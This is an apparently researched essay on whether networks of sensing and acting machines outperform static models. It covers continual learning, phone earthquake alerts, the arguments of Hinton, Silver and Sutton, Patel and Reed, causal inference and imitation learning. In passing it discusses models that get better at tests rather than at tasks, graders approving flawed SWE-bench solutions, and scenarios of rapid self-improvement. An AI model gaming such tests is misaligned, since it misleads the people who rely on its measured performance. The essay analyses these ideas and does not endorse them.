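# Would a network of machines with many sensors and actuators be qualitatively more capable than a single static model?

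## What is being compared, and what "qualitatively more capable" could mean

Most artificial intelligence in use today runs on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights slightly whenever its output is wrong. The weights store everything the network learns, and developers usually don't change them after training. A static model is a neural network that learned from a fixed dataset and keeps the same weights while people use it.

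A networked system consists of many machines that sense, act or compute in different places and share data, weights or messages. Some researchers expect such systems to gain abilities that no fixed dataset can supply. The rival explanation is that any advantage comes only from having more data and computing power, which a single model could have too.

### A chatbot and an earthquake alarm

The language model behind a chatbot is a familiar example of a static model. Developers train it, freeze its weights and release it, which *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the norm. Praising the chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and when the chatbot seems to remember someone, it is reading notes from a separate database. The weights change when the provider updates the model, at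 intervals of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

Developers freeze the weights partly because malicious users could teach the model to be racist if every user's feedback changed them. A network that trains on new material also tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means trying to update a model's weights during use without that loss. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) groups the methods into rehearsing old examples, limiting how far the weights may move, and changing the network's structure.

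Android's earthquake alert system is an example of a networked system. Every Android phone has an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when someone turns the phone sideways. A phone lying still can detect an earthquake's fast first wave and send a signal, with its rough location, to Google's server. Phones also shake for other reasons, so the server checks signals from many phones to determine whether an earthquake has begun. The aim is to alert people before the slower, more damaging second wave reaches them (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years, with alerts in 98 countries.

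The accelerometer is a sensor, which gives a system information about the world, and the alert is an actuator, which lets the system change the world. Sensors and actuators can both be software. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) count running code and calling another program's interface as actions, alongside operating a telescope or moving a robotic arm in a laboratory.

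### Four differences that come apart

The chatbot and the alarm differ in several ways at once, which makes it easy to credit one difference with the effect of another.

Live input is current information that a model receives while in use, without any change to its weights. A frozen chatbot that searches the web has only live input, because it chooses its search terms but reads what other people recorded and tests nothing itself. Google Maps, for example, receives current traffic speeds, but DeepMind (2020), the AI laboratory that worked on its arrival times, pointed out that these speeds do not account for the traffic a driver will meet 10, 20 or 50 minutes into the trip. To forecast that traffic, Google combines the current speeds with a record of the usual traffic on each road, and a trained model makes the prediction.

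Chosen action is the ability to decide what to try next, and so what data to obtain. A system with this ability can learn from experience, meaning data it produces by acting and observing the results, rather than data others recorded. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which changes the system's policy, its mapping from observations to actions, so that actions that lead to reward become more likely. A single machine can do all of this. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and, by Silver and Sutton's account, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The network of Android phones, by contrast, has an enormous number of actuators but almost no chosen action, because its alerts act on people without affecting which earthquake the phones will record next.

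Pooled experience is what many machines have encountered separately, combined in one shared model or store. Hospitals can pool experience without live input or chosen action. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patient records, keeps the records, and sends back only the changes to the model's weights.

The remaining difference is added compute, which means more processing power, wherever it is located, without new information about the world. Ten copies of a language model that discuss a question using the same documents have little besides added compute.

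Whether a system changes its weights during use is separate from whether it is a network. Fan and colleagues gave a single model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice problems. The model wrote an edit to itself that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. A huge network, on the other hand, can run without changing any weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes three places where a system can keep what it picks up after training: the context (the text in front of the model), the weights, and an external memory. A network can store what it gathers in any of them.

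The four differences matter because training data have gaps. Coverage is how much of the range of situations a system will face appears in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. Phones in more towns widen coverage, and live input helps when the world has changed since the training data were collected. A system that chooses its actions can seek out situations it handles badly. Added compute can only extract more from the information the system already has.

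### Impossible, impossible below a certain size, or just slower

On the strictest definition, a network is qualitatively more capable if it can do something that a static model could not do with any amount of the same kind of data. The earthquake alarm easily meets this standard, because a model trained on every archived seismogram still could not detect that the ground in Türkiye started to move five seconds ago. But the same frozen model could detect it if connected to a live feed, so the example shows only the advantage of live input.

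Silver and Sutton offer a more interesting candidate. They argue that an AI that learned to reason from the human thought of 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newtonian terms, and that getting past Newton took hypotheses, experiments and observed results. If so, more text from the same period would have been no substitute. But the claim depends on what counts as the "same kind of data". If the static model can train on the laboratory records of later centuries, the claim becomes much weaker, because the dataset then includes the results of other people's experiments.

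Another reading concerns size: an ability appears only once the network has more than some number of members. Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025), in *How many more is different?*, collect natural cases. Colonies of 700 or more pharaoh ants foraged along scent trails in one experiment, while colonies of 600 or fewer did not. A cluster of water molecules needs roughly 90 to sustain ice. The ant case has a simple model. Suppose a colony has *n* ants, of which *x* are on the trail. Each ant off the trail joins it at a rate *q* + *rx*, where *q* is the rate of finding it unaided and *rx* is the pull of the ants already there. Ants leave at a total rate that levels off near *s*, because a busier trail is harder to lose. A stable trail then exists only if *n* exceeds roughly

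2√(*s*/*r*) − *q*/*r*.

With the values in their simulation (*q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.002, *s* = 2), the threshold is about 50 ants. Each ant follows the same rules above and below that number. Growth can also remove a behaviour. In a model of ants choosing between two identical paths, a small colony crowds onto one path and then the other, while a colony of more than about 50 spreads over both.

The best-known claims of this type in AI are about the size of one model, not the number of machines. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The standard objection, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that the jump may come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task takes ten steps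 and the score counts only fully correct answers. If the success rate per step climbs smoothly from 50% to 90%, the score rises from about 0.1% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new ability on a chart. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps but not all. Testing a claimed threshold in network size therefore requires a graded measure of performance and several network sizes on each side of the threshold.

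On the weakest reading, the network reaches the same ability sooner or with fewer resources, which is a difference of degree. *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (2026) models a group whose members all watch for a threat. With false alarms held to one in a hundred, a group of 20 detects the threat 2.6 times faster than a lone watcher. To get this gain, each member has to demand more evidence than a lone watcher would. If any of *N* members can set off the alarm and each has a false-alarm probability *q*, the group's false-alarm probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Twenty watchers who are each wrong 1% of the time would therefore raise a false alarm 18% of the time.

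When there is a deadline, a difference of degree can still determine whether a system is useful. An earthquake warning, for example, is useless to someone who gets it after the shaking. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android phones detected the 2025 Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began, sooner than traditional stations did. The stations could detect the same earthquake, so by the definitions above the phones' advantage is one of degree.

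### What a fair test holds equal

*Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result that surpasses what the best member could achieve alone. This requires real exchange, since agents that never read each other's output are just separate agents. But the definition doesn't limit computing, so twenty agents may beat the best of the twenty merely because they do twenty times as much of it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets a stricter standard by comparing a team with the best single agent when both use the same total amount of computing, including messages. A message of *m* tokens (the word fragments that language models process) counts as about 2*m* tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

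The comparison should equalise total data as well as compute, though data is harder to equalise. If the network gathered more data than the static model received, it may do better only because it had more data. The most informative control is a static model trained on everything the network's machines recorded. If that model matches the network, the network's advantage came from the data, and acting was a way of collecting it, possibly the only practical one. Both systems should also get the same amount of human help, including labels, repairs and engineers' work fixing problems.

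A network and a static model could also differ only because they learn by different methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* notes that researchers usually test each method under its own type of budget, so fair comparisons are rare. With the same base model and the same compute budget per stage, the methods behaved very differently. A technique that rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when the subject changed to biology.

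Few real comparisons hold all of this equal. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that studies reporting positive results for teams of AI agents seldom match even compute. The studies that do control something control different things: reasoning tokens in one, the number of steps in another, and dollars counted afterwards in a third. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a cap on all tokens would mostly have penalized the team for rereading the same prompts. They capped written tokens instead. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of team the same allowance of thinking tokens for questions that chain several facts together. The single agent matched or beat the best team at every allowance except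 the smallest. This is decent evidence that added compute explains many reported gains from teams. It doesn't apply to networks whose members observe different parts of the world, because all the agents in this study worked from the same question.

The earthquake alarm shows why such controls are rare outside the laboratory. Over three years, the median error of its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25. The phones recorded thousands more earthquakes in that time, but the team also examined particular earthquakes and collected feedback from users, as Stogaitis describes. To separate the effect of the data from that of the engineering, Google would have needed a second team working for the same three years with a fixed set of recordings. That would have been expensive, and the result would not have warned anyone of an earthquake.

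### Limits on an "unbounded" network

Real networks have limited sensors and compute, though people arguing about them sometimes assume otherwise. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) describes these limits in a smaller phone network, the Earthquake Network app, during the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023. Phones in this network do not transmit the full record of the shaking. Each sends only its coordinates and the peak acceleration over three seconds. Of the 53 phones monitoring within 100 km of the epicentre, 20 contributed to the detection, which came 12.1 seconds after the earthquake began. Much of that delay was the time seismic waves took to reach the phones, which more phones nearby would have shortened but more computing would not. Within hours the number of Turkish users rose from 33,000 to 225,000.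 This growth overloaded the servers, and as a result the network missed the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that followed nine hours after the first.

Networks of language models also have a bandwidth limit. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* shows that a model that can read *W* tokens at once can take in at most *W*/*m* messages of length *m*. For example, a model with room for 100,000 tokens can read 1,000-token reports from at most 100 other models at once.

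Physical trials are slow and mostly unrepeatable. Unlike a chess program, which can return to the same position a million times, a robot that drops a glass can't go back and try again. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can simply reset a real environment, so a deployed agent gets one attempt at each scenario. The system stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly, which gets more use out of the data without adding new trials.

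Labels are the remaining bottleneck. Silver and Sutton hope to avoid relying on human judges by using grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as a heart rate, an exam result or a carbon dioxide reading. Where such a signal exists, a network can collect it in bulk, though people still have to decide which readings count as success. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods depend on people to feed them neatly packaged data. More sensors do not remove that dependence. A thousand hospitals can supply a million scans, but until doctors label them, there are no correct diagnoses to compare with the model's output during training.

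## The arguments that a network would learn what a single model cannot

Several researchers and writers expect networks to matter a great deal despite these limits, for different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton argues from the ease of copying software, David Silver and Richard Sutton from a shortage of useful data, Dwarkesh Patel from what workers learn on the job, and Tom Reed from the lack of records of most kinds of work.

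### Hinton: copies that average what they learn

Hinton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Toronto, contrasts computers with brains. A person's knowledge depends on the connections between that person's own neurons, which nobody can copy into another head. People therefore teach each other through language, and by Hinton's estimate a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information, according to Jason vs the Noise (2026). (One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.) Computers don't have this problem. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues roughly as follows:

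1. Many machines can run exact copies of one neural network.
2. Each copy can study different data and work out how its weights should change.
3. The copies can then average their changes, so that each benefits from what all of them studied.
4. Therefore a group of copies can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

The usual figure for the size of the exchange comes from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt in which Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. That is ten billion times as much as a sentence contains. *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, describes 10,000 copies that each take a different course and all end up knowing the material from every course.

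This is a good argument that software can learn more than a person. It is a much weaker argument for networks over static models, because Hinton's own examples of successful sharing, GPT-4 and Gemini, are static models. Developers already train a large model by splitting the data among thousands of chips and averaging the results. Suppose *K* machines hold the same weights *w*, and machine *k* measures the error *L*ₖ(*w*) on its own equal share of the data. Each machine calculates a gradient, ∇*L*ₖ, which shows how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The error on all the data is the average of the *L*ₖ, so its gradient is the average of the machines' gradients. When the machines average and take a step of size *η*, the new weights are

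*w* − *η* · (1/*K*) Σ ∇*L*ₖ(*w*),

which is exactly the step that one enormous machine would take if it held all the data. The match is exact only if the machines average after every step. Copies that train separately for longer can drift apart, and averaging then gives no such guarantee.

The trillion bits are also misleading as a measure of learning. Suppose one copy studies a book of 500,000 characters, which takes up about 4 million bits as plain text. The copy calculates its weight change from the book and from starting weights that the other copies already have, so the change can't contain more information about the world than the book does. Sending the change would still take 250,000 times as many bits as sending the book.

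Most of the data that processors exchange in ordinary training may be unnecessary. Clark (2024) reports that Nous Research, an AI company, trained a language model with 1.2 billion weights on 105 billion tokens while its processors exchanged 857 times less data than usual. The model scored about as well as one trained the ordinary way.

The exchange saves computing because the other 9,999 copies don't have to study the book themselves. But 10,000 copies that take 10,000 courses still do 10,000 courses' worth of work, so the claim in the lecture notes that knowledge grows faster than computing power doesn't follow. Averaging also helps when the data can't leave the machine, as with hospital records.

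Only the part of the argument about pooled experience remains. If the copies are in different places and observe things that nobody has recorded, together they will learn more than a model trained on existing records. Hinton expects richer data to help too. In a talk at the University of Toronto, he said that neural networks could learn much faster if they also manipulated things.

### Silver and Sutton: experience in place of human data

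Silver and Sutton make the need for new data the centre of their case. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former student, worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Their argument has these steps:

1. In mathematics, coding and science, AI models have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that can still improve them.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in that data.
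3. A fixed procedure for generating artificial data soon stops helping as the model improves.
4. An agent that acts in the world keeps getting new data suited to its current ability.
5. Therefore AI will go far beyond human ability in many fields only by learning mostly from its own experience.

They want this experience to come in long streams instead of separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet for months, and change advice that didn't work. They object to human judges because an expert who rates an answer before anyone has tried it can't reward a strategy the expert fails to appreciate, which limits what the model can discover.

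In July 2026, BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that Sutton and Khurram Javed had left Keen Technologies, another AI research company, to found Oak Lab. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient", and wants an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. The company is named after a design that Sutton outlined in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). In this design, every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which controls how far a new example can move it. Most weights would barely move, which should protect what the system already knows.

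Oak Lab is based on the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Any agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would have to understand how such a drone should fly before they could generate useful training data for it, but the drone could learn this itself by practising.

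The best reply to the claim that data are running out comes from Hinton, who told Fortune (2026) that language models can become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has made a mistake somewhere, and training can use that signal without any new observation. A discovery that is missing from the data can still follow from them, as new theorems follow from old ones. This reply is convincing in mathematics. AI systems have also found new proofs that a separate program can check, which counts against Sutton's statement in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs.

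The reply is weaker outside mathematics. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. If everything a model has learned about a drug is consistent but wrong, more reasoning won't reveal the mistake, but a trial might. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials can't be rushed, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly supports letting a system choose its actions, which a single machine can do. Sutton and Javed expect many minds, because no single system could learn everything in a big world. But Javed is unenthusiastic about pooling learning in a shared model. He wants to teach his own copy something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn.

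It is also unclear whether this kind of learning requires changing weights. Silver and Sutton's 2025 definition of reinforcement learning allowed a system to adapt through its context alone. But in the 2026 interview, when the host mentioned that chatbots remember users and learn from context, Sutton objected that "their weights never change". If context is enough, a frozen model with a long memory could satisfy much of the 2025 argument.

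### Patel: one model in every job

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, is the one who makes the number of copies essential. In a June 2025 essay, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast. The models improved within a session as he corrected them, then lost what they had picked up when the session ended. His argument runs:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they learn on the job.
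2. Researchers will eventually build AI that can do this too.
3. Companies will then deploy copies of it throughout the economy.
4. Unlike people, the copies can merge what they learn.
5. Therefore one AI would in effect learn every job, and could quickly become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms.

Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", to distinguish it from the usual scenario in which AI writes the software for its own successors. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passes on the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion for how the broadly deployed version might work. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches.

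In the same essay, Patel doubts that the gains would continue at the same rate. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and he asks whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. It might, because some situations are rare. If a problem comes up in one job in a million and each agent has done one job, the chance that at least one agent has met it is 0.1% for a thousand agents and 63% for a million.

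Patel suggests that the benefit may follow a power law in the number of agents. For example, the rate of mistakes might be proportional to *n*^(−*α*), where *n* is the number of agents and a larger *α* means that mistakes fall faster as agents are added. If *α* is 0.5, going from a thousand agents to a million reduces mistakes by a factor of about 32. If *α* is 0.1, the same expansion only halves them. Patel doesn't estimate *α*, so we can't tell from his argument whether the result would be an explosion in capability or a modest improvement at great expense.

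His reasons for wanting AI to learn on the job are also in tension with his hopes for merging. To show why training in advance isn't enough, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, given how her laboratory prepares slides. He adds that such tasks differ between people and from day to day. But the more specific a skill is to one workplace, the less it helps another. Merging helps most with problems that are rare in any one workplace but similar across many.

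Combining many separately updated sets of weights may also be harder than updating one user's set, as Patel concedes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, though he expects researchers to solve the problem. Separate sets are expensive to run because chips work efficiently only when thousands of requests use the same weights at once. Patel estimates that a personal set might require a hundred times as much computing, or more. This gives companies a reason to keep everyone on one shared model.

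Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the premise that AI needs to learn the way employees do. He expects larger models, longer contexts and better memory to produce something that users can't distinguish from continual learning. He thinks models perform poorly partly because nobody gives them the relevant information. He cites an estimate that everything he has published on Interconnects comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context, but he had never tried giving it to one. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi similarly suggests that Patel could start each session by showing the model a curated set of his past edits.

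Lambert's reply is persuasive for jobs that leave a good written record. He accepts that harder work, such as original biological research, requires behaviour that models have to learn from scratch. His solution also wouldn't produce Patel's explosion, because putting one company's files in a model's context teaches it nothing about other companies. If Lambert is right, live input and more computing would provide much of the practical value that Patel expects from learning on the job, without merging.

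Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's June essay, thinks the gap between AI and human learning is one of degree. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, or roughly 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computing, a single company would already have enough to make it vastly superhuman. The decisive advance would then be a better learning method, though a network might still be useful as a source of things to learn from.

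### Reed: data that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, addresses the possibility that a company could skip the outside world altogether. Some forecasters expect that once AI can do AI research, a data centre full of AI researchers will soon produce systems that are better than people at everything. Reed thinks such systems would mostly get better at tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His argument, slightly condensed, is:

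1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulation doesn't help either, because researchers can't tell whether a simulated success is real, and because the outcome depends on what people in a market want, which is unknown until they act.
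5. Therefore superintelligence in most fields will require deploying AI throughout the economy.

Reed uses "data" to mean records of people doing a task, rather than writing about it. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code online, and that code is the work itself. For closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, there are only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. He also reports that companies improve their models by building practice environments one at a time, with an engineer spending about a week to fix a single weakness. This work would be unnecessary if skills carried over easily from one field to another.

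A simulation can help even where no data exists, as Reed's comparison shows. AlphaZero needed neither commentary nor records of human games. It played against itself, which was possible because programmers could write down the rules of chess exactly, and Silver and Sutton point out that it found strategies that changed how people play. A lack of records therefore rules out a useful simulation only when nobody understands the situation well enough to build one.

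Reed's other game, Twilight Imperium, has the same problem. It is a board game that takes about twelve hours, and Reed finds that the plans he makes between games fail almost immediately. But a program could play thousands of games against copies of itself, because the rules are written down. The copies might not play like Reed's friends, and that difference is a better argument for practice with real people than the failure of his plans.

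For markets, Reed adds a premise from the economist Friedrich Hayek that people reveal what they want through what they do, so some of the information doesn't exist until a seller makes an offer. This is plausible for a new product, or for rivals' responses to an AI's own strategy. It is less plausible for everyday purchases, since shops have long records of what customers bought. Even when preferences are unknown, a simulator could invent different customers for each run, so that the agent practised finding out what people want. Reed doubts that AI researchers could perfect such a learning method without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. That is a reasonable doubt about how good the simulated customers would be, but practising on them could still be useful.

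His evidence about testing is similar. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders approve on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems. The benchmark therefore exaggerates progress, but its inaccurate feedback can still be worth training on because more than half of the approved solutions would pass human review.

Self-driving cars suggest that Reed's conclusion is partly right. In the podcast interview with Sutton and Javed, the host pointed out that several newer companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and corrected it. If so, simulation can multiply the value of real data but can't completely replace them. Reed would then be right that a sealed data centre is missing something, though it could need far less real-world contact than deployment throughout the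 economy would provide.

Reed also mentions that instead of relying on deployment, a company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. That would be slow and expensive, but it would produce a fixed dataset that a static model could train on. The dataset would go out of date if, as the researcher Herbie Bradley suggests, jobs change in response to AI.

Like Silver and Sutton's argument, this one depends on action, and a single machine could act. More machines would mostly speed up the learning. A thousand shops can test a thousand prices in a week, but adding machines can't shorten the test of a treatment that takes two years to show results.

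### What each argument predicts

Hinton's argument is the easiest to test. If averaging weights adds something beyond the data, copies of a model that average their weights should beat a single model trained on the same data with the same amount of compute. The arithmetic of gradients implies that the two should perform equally well if the copies average at every step. The copies should also be able to communicate far less without performing worse, and the Nous Research result already suggests that they can.

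Silver and Sutton predict that data from agents' own experience will eventually exceed human data in both scale and quality. The important results would be in fields without exact rules, since programs such as AlphaZero have already shown what experience can do in games. Sutton hopes to have greatly improved continual learning within a couple of years. Javed thinks an agent with a trillion weights could run on 20 watts in five to ten years, though he says that just storing that many weights in today's memory chips would probably take more than 20 watts.

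In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Lambert expected systems that seem to adapt rapidly, through better use of context, in about 2027. For a direct comparison, researchers would place two copies of a model with the same employer for the same six months, with one updating its weights and the other only keeping notes. To test merging and estimate *α*, they would train on data from 10, 100 and 1,000 workplaces and measure performance at a workplace that contributed no data.

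If Reed is right, companies that automate their own research should pull ahead in coding, while their models remain mediocre at tasks such as management and negotiation until they are deployed to do them. He also expects owners of unusual data to gain bargaining power, and AI companies to take over whole lines of business to get such data. Those commercial predictions are weaker tests, because a company might buy a profitable business for the profits. A more informative test would be to train one agent entirely in a simulated market and another in a real one, then have both run real shops. The time the first agent needed to catch up would measure how much the simulation had missed.

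## What can be proved about watching, acting and pooling

Theorists have worked out how much data a passive learner needs, how much less it may need if it chooses its own trials, and how much faster it learns when others share their data. These results hold only under assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy in full, but they help separate the advantages of acting from the advantages of having many machines.

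### Records that cannot show what causes what

Suppose researchers measure the level of a hormone, *X*, and the severity of an illness, *Y*, in an unlimited number of patients. They scale both measurements to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and find a correlation of 0.8. Two explanations fit:

- The hormone causes the illness. *X* varies by itself, and *Y* = 0.8*X* + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.
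- The illness raises the hormone. *Y* varies by itself, and *X* = 0.8*Y* + noise, again with variance 0.36.

If everything follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, these explanations predict the same records. Under both, patients whose hormone level happens to be 2 have an average severity of 1.6. Suppose a doctor then injects the hormone to bring a random group of patients to a level of 2. Their average severity becomes 1.6 if the hormone causes the illness, but stays at 0 if the illness raises the hormone, because the injections then don't affect the illness.

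A few injections will settle the question, but more records won't, because the explanations fit any set of records equally well. Suppose the doctor injects one patient and blames the hormone if the severity is above 1. That rule is right 84% of the time, whichever explanation is true. Applied to the average severity of nine injected patients, it is right 99.9% of the time.

An injection is what researchers call an intervention, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines as fixing a variable from outside, removing the influence of whatever normally determines it. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, as in the hormone example, passive observations don't determine the effects of interventions. The proof in *Uncertainty Quantification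 and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) suggests an intuitive reason, which is that records contain only the results of actions people took. Nobody knows how an untreated patient would have responded to treatment, so different answers are compatible with the same records.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which the missing information grows in proportion to the square of the number of variables, even when the learner has infinite passive data.

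Researchers who know or assume which variables can affect which others can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention without performing one, which is useful when an experiment would be unethical. In the hormone example, it would be enough to know that the hormone rises years before anyone falls ill and that nothing else affects both the hormone and the illness.

Published trials can fill the gap too, because a static model that trains on them has more than passive observations.

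### Choosing the next test

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, even when passive data would eventually give the answer. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to locate that threshold to within 0.001. If the test temperatures are random, the closest one on each side of the threshold is typically about 1/*n* away after *n* tests, so she needs about 1,000 tests. If she can choose the temperatures, she tests the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats, which narrows the range to 1/1,024 after ten tests. In general, as *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains, passive learning needs on the order of 1/*ε* labelled examples to reach an error of *ε*, while active learning needs on the order of log(1/*ε*).

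Choosing all the temperatures in advance barely helps, since an evenly spaced grid would take 999 tests. The saving comes from using each result to choose the next test. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a way to give this advantage to any passive method. The learner sorts *m* unlabelled examples, finds where the label changes by repeated halving, and then fills in the remaining labels itself. It needs to request only log₂(*m*) + 1 labels, or about 11 for 1,000 examples.

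The example assumes that every test gives the correct result, but some errors are tolerable. If one test in ten is wrong at random, the engineer can run each test seven times and take the majority result. That makes 70 tests, with roughly a 3% chance that at least one majority result is wrong.

The advantage disappears in a different kind of problem. Suppose the part fails only within a band of temperatures 0.001 wide, perhaps because it resonates there. A test outside the band reveals almost nothing about where the band is, so the engineer may need about 1,000 tests to find it. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that active learning never needs more labels than passive learning, because an active learner can always choose at random. But it clearly improves on passive learning only for some classes of problem.

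### Learning from an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what an expert would do, using a fixed set of demonstrations. Its classic weakness is that a small mistake can lead to a situation the expert never got into, where the policy has no examples to follow. Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake with probability *ε* = 0.001 at each step, and stays lost for the rest of the run after its first mistake. If each run has *T* = 100 steps, the driver gets lost in about 10% of runs, with half the run left on average, so it wastes an average of about five steps per run. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the waste, because the driver is nearly twice as likely to get lost and wastes about twice as many steps when it does.

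Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra cost of cloning is at most *εT*², and that some problems do have a cost that grows this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
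3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

The extra cost is then about *uTε*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to get the car back on the road, *u* is about 3 and the expected extra cost is 0.3 steps. The comparison is slightly unfair to cloning, because *ε* is now the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, which may be harder. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, *u* is as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

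For more than a decade, these bounds looked like a strong theoretical reason for interaction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap can close without interaction when the clone is trained with the logarithmic loss, a penalty of log(1/*p*) when the policy gives probability *p* to the expert's action. Developers train language models with the same loss. The paper's main result also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner's class of policies includes the expert's policy, and that the learner's policy uses the same weights at every step.

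Under these conditions, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run is on the order of log|Π|/*n*, regardless of the run's length, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and *n* the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance is about 0.7%, ignoring constants. In a run of 100 steps, the expected loss is then at most 0.7 steps, compared with 69 under the older analysis. Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on this rate for every class of policies.

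Their experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Longer runs did not significantly reduce performance on a simulated two-legged walker or an Atari game, but they did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

The result weakens the case for interaction but doesn't eliminate it. In one of the paper's examples, a situation that the expert never enters would reveal which of two experts the learner should be copying. A learner that deliberately enters that situation needs only a few runs. Demonstrations never include it, and DAgger doesn't steer the learner toward it.

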